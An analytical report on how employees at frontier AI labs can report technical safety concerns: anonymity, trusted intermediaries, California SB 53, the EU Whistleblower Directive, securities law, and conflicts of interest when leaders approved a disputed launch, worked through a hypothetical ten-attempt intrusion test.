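The researcher can tell the reviewer where to find a log instead of attaching it. This fits Anthropic's rule, since the sensitive material stays on the company's systems and the RSO presumably has access. The researcher also avoids a download that the lab might record.

The pointer can still identify the researcher, because it shows that they know what the log contains. Citing the most widely read document that supports the claim is safer. For example, an employee who wanted to object to the elicitation gaps that Anthropic admitted in 2024 could have cited the internal report that disclosed them, and revealed only that they had read it. This works only if somebody has already documented the weakness.

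#### Follow-up questions

A reporter can start with a short description that doesn't reveal who they are, and add detail only if the reviewer needs it. The reviewer can ask questions that any of the 40 people could answer, such as which number in the launch memo is misleading, and avoid asking who was in the room.

The exchange depends on the reporter coming back. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how often that happens, but NAVEX sells hotlines, including the one AIWI identified at Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. At the median organisation in its data, reporters returned to 31% of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% in 2024 but below a peak of 36% in 2019. Reporters never returned to most of these reports, so a reviewer's questions would have gone unanswered. Someone worried about a launch may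 be more persistent than the average reporter, but each round of questions takes time, and the launch may be ten days away. Each answer also gives readers more text and facts that they could use to identify the reporter.

#### Disguising the style

Zhang and Zhang also used their system to guide a rewrite of each text that kept the meaning but made the author harder to identify. A researcher could similarly rewrite a report with a chatbot. But pasting a confidential safety report into another company's chatbot could itself be a leak, and the employer's own chatbot may keep a record of the conversation. Rewriting also keeps the facts, so it would not hide that the author had seen the logs.

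#### A trusted intermediary

The researcher could give up anonymity for confidentiality by telling one compliance officer who they are and trusting that officer to keep it secret. The officer could then question the researcher in detail face to face, look at the logs with them, and put a neutral question to the experts. To hide where the question came from, the officer could ask about the number of attempts in every test for the launch, not just the intrusion test. This would mean more work for everyone, but it would probably produce a better technical check than exchanging anonymous messages.

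The drawback is that the researcher has to trust the company. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Anthropic said their policies include confidentiality commitments for people who give their names, while Google DeepMind chose an answer that mentions only the technical protection of anonymous reports. OpenAI's most precise promise applies only in the European Union, where it will not disclose "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced" beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. In the example, this promise could cover the detail about the seventh attempt. AIWI points out that employees elsewhere can't tell whether they have similar protection.

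An intermediary outside the company avoids that dependence. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent technical experts questions. The insiders and AIWI choose the experts together, and the insiders are not supposed to reveal confidential information. Such an expert could easily tell the researcher what ten failures in a row do and don't prove, because that is a statistical question. But the expert couldn't judge whether the lab's test was adequate without knowing how it worked, and the lab doesn't have to accept the expert's opinion.

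Talking to outsiders also carries a risk. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, and a researcher may not be sure when a general question becomes a disclosure. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed for what it called mishandling sensitive information, says the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, according to KJZZ. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

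### How often do anonymous reports hold up?

Anonymous reports are common in other industries. They made up 55% of all reports in 2025 at the median organisation in NAVEX's data, which cover 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports. Most of those 2.37 million reports concern ordinary workplace matters such as misconduct, patient care and conflicts of interest.

At the median organisation, investigators found 34% of anonymous allegations to be at least partly correct, compared with 50% of those from people who gave their names. The gap has hardly changed since 2023. A company that ignored its anonymous reports would still miss many true ones.

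The real gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for insufficient information. Investigators are likely to close a vague anonymous report for this reason if its author never follows up. If they closed 30 of 100 anonymous reports this way and confirmed 34% of the rest, they would have confirmed only about 24 of the original 100.

Some of the gap probably exists because the complaints people tend to make anonymously are harder to prove. In 2025, 8% of data-privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of allegations. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 32% of allegations. A missing privacy control is easier to prove than a manager's bias, whoever reports it. The nearest category to a technical safety concern may be product quality and safety, where 18% of reports were anonymous and investigators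 confirmed 69% of allegations. That is mildly encouraging, but a faulty product is usually easier to recognise than a weak capability test.

It is also unclear how much follow-up helps. NAVEX links the rise in return visits in 2025 to a slight increase in confirmed anonymous reports, but its published figure is 34% in both years, so any increase was less than one percentage point. The way people report may matter too, since investigators confirmed 39% of online reports and 33% of phone reports, even though online reporters were more often anonymous. Online reports may be confirmed more often because people who write can organise their evidence and attach documents, which would matter even more in a technical case.

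AIWI wants AI companies to track and publish figures like these for their own channels, including the share of reporters who stay anonymous. It treats that share as a sign of how much staff trust the system. A confirmation rate would be harder to produce for technical safety concerns. OpenAI does not promise a finding on who was right for reports on its safety track, so it could handle every such report as its policy requires and still have no rate to publish.

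## What does the law require of these channels?

No US law required an AI lab to give its staff an anonymous way to report safety concerns until 1 January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect. The law bars "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process.

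Labs seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't be sure which ones meet the first threshold. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic clearly has enough revenue to count as large in 2027, since it took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only the computing threshold could keep it out of that category.

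### Who can use California's channel, and for what

The process is for "covered employees", which SB 53 defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers that training produces) if it causes injury or property loss, and loss of control over a model if it injures someone.

LawAI notes that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety staff assigned to catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. The journalist Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. The team that ran the intrusion test with ten attempts would almost certainly qualify. The researcher elsewhere in the company who read the results might not, and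 neither would a contractor who helped run the test, although OpenAI's policy accepts reports from contractors.

Covered employees can report two things. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

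- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The researcher would struggle to meet this definition because their complaint is about how likely the model is to get into a network, while the threshold depends on how much damage it would do once inside. LawAI also reads the law as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs, however large.

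Covered employees can also report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers, which may be easier to show. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A noncompliance report can therefore allege that the lab broke state law, if the commitment it broke is in the framework it published under SB 53. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a manager or a government agency, so employees who aren't covered under SB 53 would also be protected if they made that report.

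SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the evaluation team reasonably believed that ten attempts were enough, the lab probably didn't break this rule by publishing the team's conclusion. A disputed safety judgement is therefore hard to report under SB 53 unless the danger is catastrophic.

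### What the developer must do with a report

SB 53 requires the developer to send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for its AI safety track, so covered employees there get a timetable only from the statute. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to finish the investigation, so it could send the same "under review" message every month for a year. If the model launches ten days after the report, the first update could arrive almost three weeks after the release.

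The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's policy lets its Compliance team end a safety review without telling the board, so under this duty directors could receive reports that they would otherwise never see.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company has no duty to share it with that person. The exception does not stop the company from showing the report to the accused or letting them run the investigation, though Anthropic's RSP has separate rules for complaints about its RSO. If a report says only that an officer misread a test in good faith, the exception does not apply and the company must still share the report with that officer.

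#### What "reasonable" leaves open

SB 53 calls for a "reasonable internal process" but doesn't define "reasonable". It doesn't specify who should receive reports, whether that person must be independent of the disputed decision, how long an investigation may take or whether the reporter can appeal. LawAI worries that a company could hand the channel to its own lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI warns that if only covered employees can use the channel, the company will have fewer people to suspect.

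An employee needs only good faith to use the internal process, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger or violation to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process as the law intends and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and fired them.

The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI; the $1 million penalty doesn't apply. Anthropic took in about $10,000 every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit is probably a better deterrent, because once an employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

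Covered employees can also report to the California Attorney General, who must give the legislature an anonymised summary of these reports every year from 2027. The summary will not cover reports that stay inside the labs.

### The European Union's stricter timetable

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets more detailed rules for these channels. Companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days, designate an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. They must also keep the reporter's identity confidential. Each member state decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports, whereas SB 53 requires the developers it covers to accept them.

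The Directive probably explains some of the promises labs have made. Google DeepMind's claimed deadlines are close to the Directive's, and OpenAI's EU-only promise of confidentiality closely follows its wording.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and from August 2026 the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. This could help with the complaint about ten attempts, because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". If good practice in intrusion testing is to run hundreds of attempts, the researcher could argue that ten fell short of a legal duty, without having to show that anyone might die. An employee of a European subsidiary could make that argument, but one who works in San Francisco for the US parent probably gets little from the Directive.

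### Listed companies and their audit committees

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to anonymously submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing.

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Its co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and Nasdaq classes it as a "controlled company". That status exempts it from some rules on independent directors, but its audit committee must still handle complaints.

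OpenAI is still private, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that it had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027. Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

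A stock exchange listing does little for a technical safety concern, because the complaint channel that Sarbanes-Oxley requires of listed companies is for accounting and auditing matters, not for problems such as a weak intrusion test. Anthropic could let its audit committee's channel take safety reports too, but the Act doesn't require it to.

### Why reporting only inside the company can be risky

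Federal law may give less protection to an employee who reports a problem only to their employer than to one who reports it to the government. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a vice president at a property company said it had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, but he had not reported them to the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he could not sue under the anti-retaliation section of the 2010 financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

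Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but mainly at public companies and only when the reports concern suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules. It gives employees 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, while Dodd-Frank generally gives them six years to sue directly in court and doubles any back pay.

An Anthropic employee who tells a manager that the company has misled shareholders about a model's safety may now have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim if the company retaliates. An OpenAI employee who told a manager that the company had misled private investors would probably have no claim under either law unless they also went to the SEC. Neither law would protect someone who reported only that a test was too weak.

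The ruling gives a cautious employee a reason to contact the SEC before using the company's channel, or at the same time. Many insiders report internally first, including most of those behind the successful SEC cases that AIWI cites. They lacked Dodd-Frank's protection until they reported to the SEC.

State laws give some protection to people who report safety concerns internally. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a manager, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate. New York protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", including to a supervisor, even if no one broke a law. LawAI notes that New York's law can cover significant harm to a single person, so a researcher in a lab's New York office may have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco.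 Illinois adopted a similar standard in 2024, effective 1 January 2025. The New York and Illinois laws protect people who report but don't require employers to set up a reporting channel.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would create a federal version of that protection. It would cover people who tell their company or the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so the researcher would be more likely to qualify than under SB 53, but would still have to show that doubts about a test amount to a "specific" danger.

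The bill has not become law. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

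If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House and wants federal whistleblower protections for AI workers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

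Federal bills could override California's rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026, a bipartisan House group released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported. The draft does include some whistleblower protections of its own.

Two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a narrower bill on the most advanced models. Obernolte's office says the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". It is unclear whether that standard would displace the internal channel in California's SB 53, which is as much a matter of employment law as of AI regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November,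 Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. California's channel would be more likely to survive that version.

### Must anyone who receives a report understand it?

None of the laws now in force requires the person who receives an employee's report to have technical competence in AI. SB 53 comes closest, because it protects covered employees who take a concern to a colleague with both safety responsibilities and the authority to investigate. LawAI counts this as a strength, since such colleagues may be best placed to assess a risk. But employees have to find such a colleague themselves, and the developer can still put someone without technical competence in charge of the anonymous channel.

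The EU Directive calls for a person or department "competent" to follow up on reports, where "competent" means authorised rather than skilled. Its preamble suggests compliance officers, HR officers, lawyers and finance chiefs for the role. Staff at the public authorities that receive outside reports must be trained to handle them, but they don't need training in the subject of the report.

US securities law requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. The committee can hire outside advisers at the company's expense, so Anthropic's committee could hire someone to examine an intrusion test, but no rule requires it to.

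The FRONTIER Act would require the outside firm that annually audits a large developer's compliance with its safety framework to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. SB 53 sets no similar requirement for the person who receives an employee's report.

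## Who handles a report when the person it concerns is in the chain?

The researcher's complaint about the test is also a complaint about the decisions to stop at ten attempts, accept the result and approve the release. The report may have to pass through the people who made those decisions. Each of them is an implicated person, meaning someone whose conduct or decision the report concerns. Even an executive who misread the test in good faith is a poor choice to decide whether it was misread.

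A company can keep a report away from the person it concerns by letting reporters choose a recipient they trust, or by checking for conflicts of interest once a report arrives. But reporters often don't know who took part in a decision, and whoever checks for conflicts may work for the person who should be excluded. Anthropic mainly lets reporters choose. OpenAI uses both methods for reports of misconduct, but makes little use of either for AI safety concerns.

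### A manager

Suppose the head of evaluations cut the intrusion test from 200 attempts to ten to keep the launch on schedule. This is the easiest case, because both companies let staff bypass a manager when reporting a concern.

If the manager knew that a policy forbade the cut, the complaint is about misconduct. OpenAI says it will send such a report to the right team "after confirming no conflicts of interest exist". It doesn't say who confirms this, but it is probably Compliance, which oversees the review process.

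OpenAI doesn't define a conflict either. Its policy explains the term only in its list of misconduct, which gives the examples "self-dealing, undisclosed activities, or relationships". A colleague who helped design the test has no conflict in that sense, but has a strong reason to defend it.

If the manager simply thought that ten attempts were enough, the complaint is a safety concern. The policy's section on safety concerns includes neither the conflict check nor OpenAI's promise to handle reports "independently". The researcher can still go around the manager by writing to Compliance. But Compliance then consults subject experts, and the head of evaluations is an obvious person to ask, so the manager could still end up advising on the report.

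At Anthropic, a formal report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by default, so the manager doesn't receive it there either. The RSO will probably ask the manager why the test stopped at ten, as a fair investigator should. This is a problem only if the RSO decides the matter on the manager's answer alone.

### The compliance team

Now suppose the researcher did report the test to OpenAI's Compliance team. Compliance asked the head of evaluations, was told that ten attempts were plenty, and ended the review. The researcher thinks this was a poor way to check.

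OpenAI's policy does not describe an appeal process, and it states that "not every concern may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction". Compliance also manages the Integrity Line, so a complaint about the review goes back to the team that carried it out.

The warning is honest, since some reports will be wrong and a company can't let one person reopen a decision forever. But one more review, by someone who took no part in the first, would take little effort. It would also help Compliance, because a researcher who is unhappy with a review now has few options besides going to a regulator or a journalist.

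If Compliance deliberately suppressed the report, the researcher could report this as misconduct to HR, the legal department or the security investigators, and one of them could lead the investigation. This wouldn't work for a careless review, which isn't misconduct. A researcher who wants to stay anonymous also has to use the Integrity Line, so Compliance would receive the complaint about itself.

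OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its board or audit committee oversaw the whistleblowing function jointly with compliance, legal and HR staff. Directors could therefore, in principle, hear a complaint about Compliance, but the published policy doesn't tell staff how to reach them. The policy's appendix for the European Union names Compliance as the "impartial function" that follows up on reports, and gives no substitute if a report is about Compliance.

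Anthropic's compliance staff have less control over the outcome, because the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) investigates by default and employees can choose who receives a report. A researcher who distrusts the compliance team can send the report to an executive instead. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has no rule for reports about compliance staff, so the reporter has to judge whether those staff are implicated and, if so, choose another recipient.

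### The Responsible Scaling Officer or the head of safety

Suppose next that Anthropic's RSO saw the results, knew there were only ten attempts, and approved the release anyway. Anthropic has a rule for reports about the RSO and has changed it several times.

In 2024, an Anthropic employee described the process in an online discussion. Reports went by default to the RSO, who was then Sam McCandlish. Anyone who was worried about the RSO, or didn't trust the RSO to handle the report, could take it to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei. She was a director and Anthropic's President, and is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

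Another participant wanted the option of contacting a director other than the Amodeis. The employee agreed that it could be uncomfortable to contact Daniela about Dario, though they thought it would be fine. They said they would email another director in that situation, and would suggest that Anthropic add this option.

According to AIWI, the noncompliance policy Anthropic published in December 2025 sent reports about the RSO's behaviour directly to the President. Jared Kaplan was the RSO by then. The recipient was the same person as before, now identified as President rather than board contact.

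The February 2026 revision replaced the President with a senior leader from a list. Anthropic says the revision "expands reporting channels", but it redacted the list in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell whether Daniela Amodei is on it or whether it includes any director who is not also an executive. A public list of job titles would have avoided the possible problems with naming people, who change jobs and may not want strangers' complaints.

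In the current RSP, Anthropic promises that when a report concerns the RSO's conduct, "at least one recipient will be a member of the Board". The President would satisfy that rule if she is still a director. The rule also doesn't bar the RSO from seeing the report.

The rule's scope is also unclear. A report that the RSO ignored someone's emails plainly concerns the RSO's conduct, but a report that an intrusion test was too weak to satisfy the RSP may not mention the RSO, even though the RSO approved the release. The RSP doesn't specify who decides whether the second kind of report counts as concerning the RSO's conduct. If it goes to the RSO by default, the RSO will be the first person in a position to decide whether to step aside. The RSP also makes the RSO responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

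The rule that the employee described in 2024 handled this better. It required only that the reporter didn't trust the RSO to handle the matter, so nobody had to settle whether the RSO was implicated. Staff can still choose who receives a report, and can probably get the same result that way. A researcher who wants a director to see the report should say explicitly that it concerns the RSO's decision to approve the model.

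OpenAI has no RSO. The nearest equivalent is the head of its safety work or the leader of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If a complaint says this person accepted a weak test, Compliance receives it and decides whether and where to escalate it. OpenAI has no written rule like Anthropic's for the RSO, and its policy doesn't prohibit Compliance from sending the complaint to the SAG or consulting experts who work for that person.

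### The chief executive or the President

At Anthropic, the RSO and the chief executive approve Risk Reports together, so a complaint about the RSO's approval will often concern the chief executive too. But the RSP's special rule covers only the RSO.

Suppose the researcher's report names the chief executive. Under the RSP, the researcher should be able to choose between the RSO, who approved the same decision, and at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO". That condition excludes only the RSO's subordinates, so the executive could be the chief executive or one of the chief executive's subordinates, who presumably include most of the other executives.

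Under the December 2025 rule, a report that the RSO had approved a model on weak evidence would have gone to the President, who would have had to examine a decision her brother had helped make. Anthropic is stricter with external reviewers of its Risk Reports. It bars them from having close personal relationships with anyone at the company, and lists family relationships first. No insider could meet the whole standard, which also rules out a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company could easily apply the part about families to people who receive complaints.

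The President is senior enough to challenge an RSO, and as a director she can raise a matter with the board without asking the chief executive. If the complaint is only that the RSO failed to act on earlier reports, she may be a very good person to tell. She might also be fair in a case that involved her brother, but the researcher has to decide whether to rely on that before reporting, and some researchers will decide not to report.

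Under OpenAI's safety track, Compliance can send a complaint about the chief executive to senior leaders, the SAG, or the SSC. Senior leaders generally work for the chief executive, and the SAG advises the leadership. Only the SSC, a board committee, is above the chief executive, and the policy doesn't require Compliance to choose it. So company employees decide whether the directors learn of the complaint.

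At OpenAI, a misconduct complaint against the chief executive is better protected at the start of an investigation than at the end. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing staff could begin an investigation without management's approval, even into senior managers. But at the end of an OpenAI investigation, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. A chief executive's only manager is the board, and the policy doesn't assign this step to the board. Under the policy, OpenAI "may" notify the audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

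### A director

Suppose a director told the executives to release on time and not to bother with longer tests.

Anthropic's RSP has no rule for reports about someone in the reporting chain. A researcher who could choose the recipient would pick a different director, but whether the formal channel allows that depends on the redacted list. The informal fix from 2024, emailing another director, may work well enough at a company with few, easily identified directors. Some directors are also more independent of management than others. In 2024, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had chosen one of them.

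The Trust looks like the best recipient for a complaint about a director, but the RSP doesn't list it as one. A researcher could reach it through the internal feedback on a Risk Report, but the chief executive and the RSO pass that feedback on, even when it criticises their own decision. The RSP describes no way for the researcher to confirm that the feedback arrived.

The board's quarterly updates on noncompliance can also reveal a report to the director it implicates, who would normally read them. California's SB 53 allows a company to withhold a report from an accused director but doesn't require it to.

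OpenAI's published policy doesn't list any director as a recipient. Compliance could send a report about a director to the SSC, even if that director is a member, or to the audit committee if the report concerns serious misconduct. When Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI's overseers to hear about their dismissals in October 2026, they wrote an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. An open letter can reach directors without going through Compliance, but it isn't confidential and nobody has to answer it.

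### Could the practice be better than the policy?

In its January 2026 assessment, AIWI objected to the missing appeal and the lack of a direct path to the SSC. It also listed four commitments that it says SB 53 requires and the policy omits:

- monthly updates to the reporter
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- yearly notices telling staff about their rights
- a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders

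The last item goes a little beyond SB 53, which doesn't prescribe a separate process.

AIWI also worried that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond what statutes already provide, because American tech companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. Its other legal worry was that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report. If it did, an employee who sued for retaliation might never learn what Compliance and the lawyers had said about them. That seems most likely to matter when the accused is senior, since the lawyers will almost certainly be involved.

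AIWI concluded that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel, especially for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

The best reply is AIWI's own concession that OpenAI may do more in practice than the policy states. A staff policy need not describe every internal procedure, and SB 53 binds the companies it covers whether or not they copy its duties into their own documents. OpenAI also said in a survey answer about the 2024 policy that staff could report to the board, which suggests that at least one route existed that the published text leaves out. The 2026 text is broader than the law on one point, because it doesn't limit the anonymous line to the "covered employees" whom SB 53 protects.

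This reply should make outsiders slower to conclude that OpenAI has no safeguards, but it is much less useful to an employee considering reporting the chief executive. That employee can't rely on a practice they have never heard of. The policy tells anyone with questions to ask Compliance, but the employee may not want to do that before knowing how Compliance would treat the report. AIWI notes that the silence can lead some people to expect protection they don't have and others to stay quiet when the company would have protected them.

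### Testing independence at four points

Leaving the implicated person off the list of recipients isn't enough, because several people handle a report. Someone has to read the report first, decide what kind of complaint it is and whether it goes any further, gather the evidence and pick the experts, and decide what will change, such as whether to delay the release and repeat the test.

The table shows how this applies to a report that the RSO, or OpenAI's head of safety, approved a launch based on ten attempts.

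| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The reporter can choose among several teams | Compliance | The reporter can choose someone other than the RSO, and a director must be among the recipients |
| Sorting | An unnamed person checks for conflicts and assigns the case | Compliance and experts, with no stated conflict check | The RSP doesn't say who decides that the report concerns the RSO's conduct |
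| Fact-finding | An investigator who has passed the conflict check | Compliance, with experts who may work for the head of safety | The RSP doesn't say who replaces the RSO as investigator |
| Remedy | The "appropriate manager" agrees on the outcome | Whoever receives the escalation, if there is one | The company promises corrective action, but the RSP doesn't say who orders it |

Anthropic does best at intake, and OpenAI's misconduct track does best at fact-finding, but neither company's published rules clearly exclude the implicated person at all four points.

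Fact-finding is harder to keep independent in a technical case than in an ordinary one. If an employee accuses a finance chief of fraud, the company can bring in accountants who have never met the accused. In the example, the people who can read the logs probably work for the head of safety, so an expert who tells Compliance that the test was too weak is also saying that their boss was wrong. OpenAI checks for conflicts when it assigns a case on the misconduct track, but even there the policy doesn't extend the check to experts the investigator consults later.

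It matters just as much who decides the remedy. An independent investigator might prove that the test needed 200 attempts and then have to give that finding to the executive who accepted ten. The first three steps will have achieved very little if that executive decides what happens next.

### Everyone who approved the release

All these rules depend on the company having somebody suitable to handle the report in place of the implicated person. They work when a manager hides a result, but work badly when the leadership as a whole has approved the release.

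Suppose 12 senior people at a lab could plausibly take charge of the report, and nine of them, including the RSO, were in the meeting that approved the launch. If the company excludes the RSO, eight of the remaining 11 were in the meeting, so the share of possible reviewers with a stake in the decision falls from 75% to about 73%. To get a reviewer with no stake, the company would have to exclude all nine. The other three may have missed the meeting because, like the heads of finance or property, they know little about intrusion tests.

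How much this matters depends on what the nine had read. If they had read in the launch memo only that the model had failed the test, they never decided that ten attempts were enough. They would learn something new from the report, could consider it fairly without admitting to a bad judgement, and might even be grateful for it. AIWI advises insiders to ask themselves how likely it is that senior management doesn't already know about the problem. The answer can help them judge whether managers will consider the report fairly.

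If the memo gave the number and the nine accepted it, they would be reviewing their own decision. They could do this badly even if they were honest, because the argument for ten attempts has already convinced them once and will tend to convince them again.

In OpenAI's procedural review, Compliance can close a report if it finds that the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement". That is easier to show when more leaders approved the launch, but it also means fewer people are left who could give a second opinion.

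Anthropic has a similar problem with its strongest safeguard, the rule that the board and the Trust must approve certain Risk Reports. The rule lets more people stop a bad decision before it takes effect. But once they have all approved a report, a researcher who still objects can't appeal to anyone with authority over the decision who didn't take part in it.

When a report concerns the whole leadership, the company has to look outside for someone to handle it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect staff who go to external parties in several situations, including when management or the board is implicated. OpenAI noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which is narrower than what the institute had asked about, as the question also covered journalists and civil-society groups. An agency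 may also have nothing to enforce if the dispute is over a safety judgement and nobody broke a rule. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's October dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps to lead AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer, but a company most obviously has to judge itself when a complaint concerns its whole leadership.

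Outside evaluators embedded in a lab could give the researcher another route. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic said employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An intrusion test seems to fall outside those categories, so the researcher could probably show METR the ten attempts. METR's staff would understand the complaint and took no part in the approval. However, talking to them isn't the same as filing a report, and the arrangement as described doesn't give them the power to delay a launch.

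OpenAI's version is more restrictive. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, can speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But a researcher who isn't on the list can't report a mistake by the whole leadership to Apollo without the company finding out first.

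## Can a board committee judge a technical safety concern?

Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives the report about the ten attempts and puts it on an agenda. Its directors have the researcher's complaint, the evaluation team's reply and perhaps an hour to discuss them. What they can do in that hour depends on which question they try to answer.

### Three questions about one report

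The directors could ask whether the right executives approved the launch and knew about the test results, whether the lab followed its safety framework, or whether the researcher is right that the model is more dangerous than the test suggested.

A lawyer can answer the question about process from emails and meeting notes. To check whether the evaluation team followed the framework, someone has to compare its rules with what the team did. Only the question about the model needs a technical review by someone who understands the test.

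Whether a lab followed a sound approval process and whether its model is safe are separate questions, and the answers can easily differ. If the launch memo gave the number of test attempts, the right executives read it, and the framework sets no minimum, then the process was sound and the lab followed its framework. The model might still be able to break into a network on one attempt in 20. At another lab, an executive might approve a launch without reading anything, and that model might be harmless.

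OpenAI's Compliance team reviews procedure, checking whether the right people have "sufficient information". OpenAI describes the process only as a way to raise concerns "for input and consideration", so Compliance could find that the executives had all the information anyone had gathered without finding out whether it was enough. A generous reading of "sufficient information" would cover that technical question too, since ten attempts may provide too little information about the model.

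Directors who try to check a model against the lab's safety framework may find that it has no rule on the point. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework contained no safeguards for models at its highest capability level, "critical", because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. When the coalition wrote, OpenAI had already announced that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework, but until it did, directors had no standard to check Astra's safeguards against.

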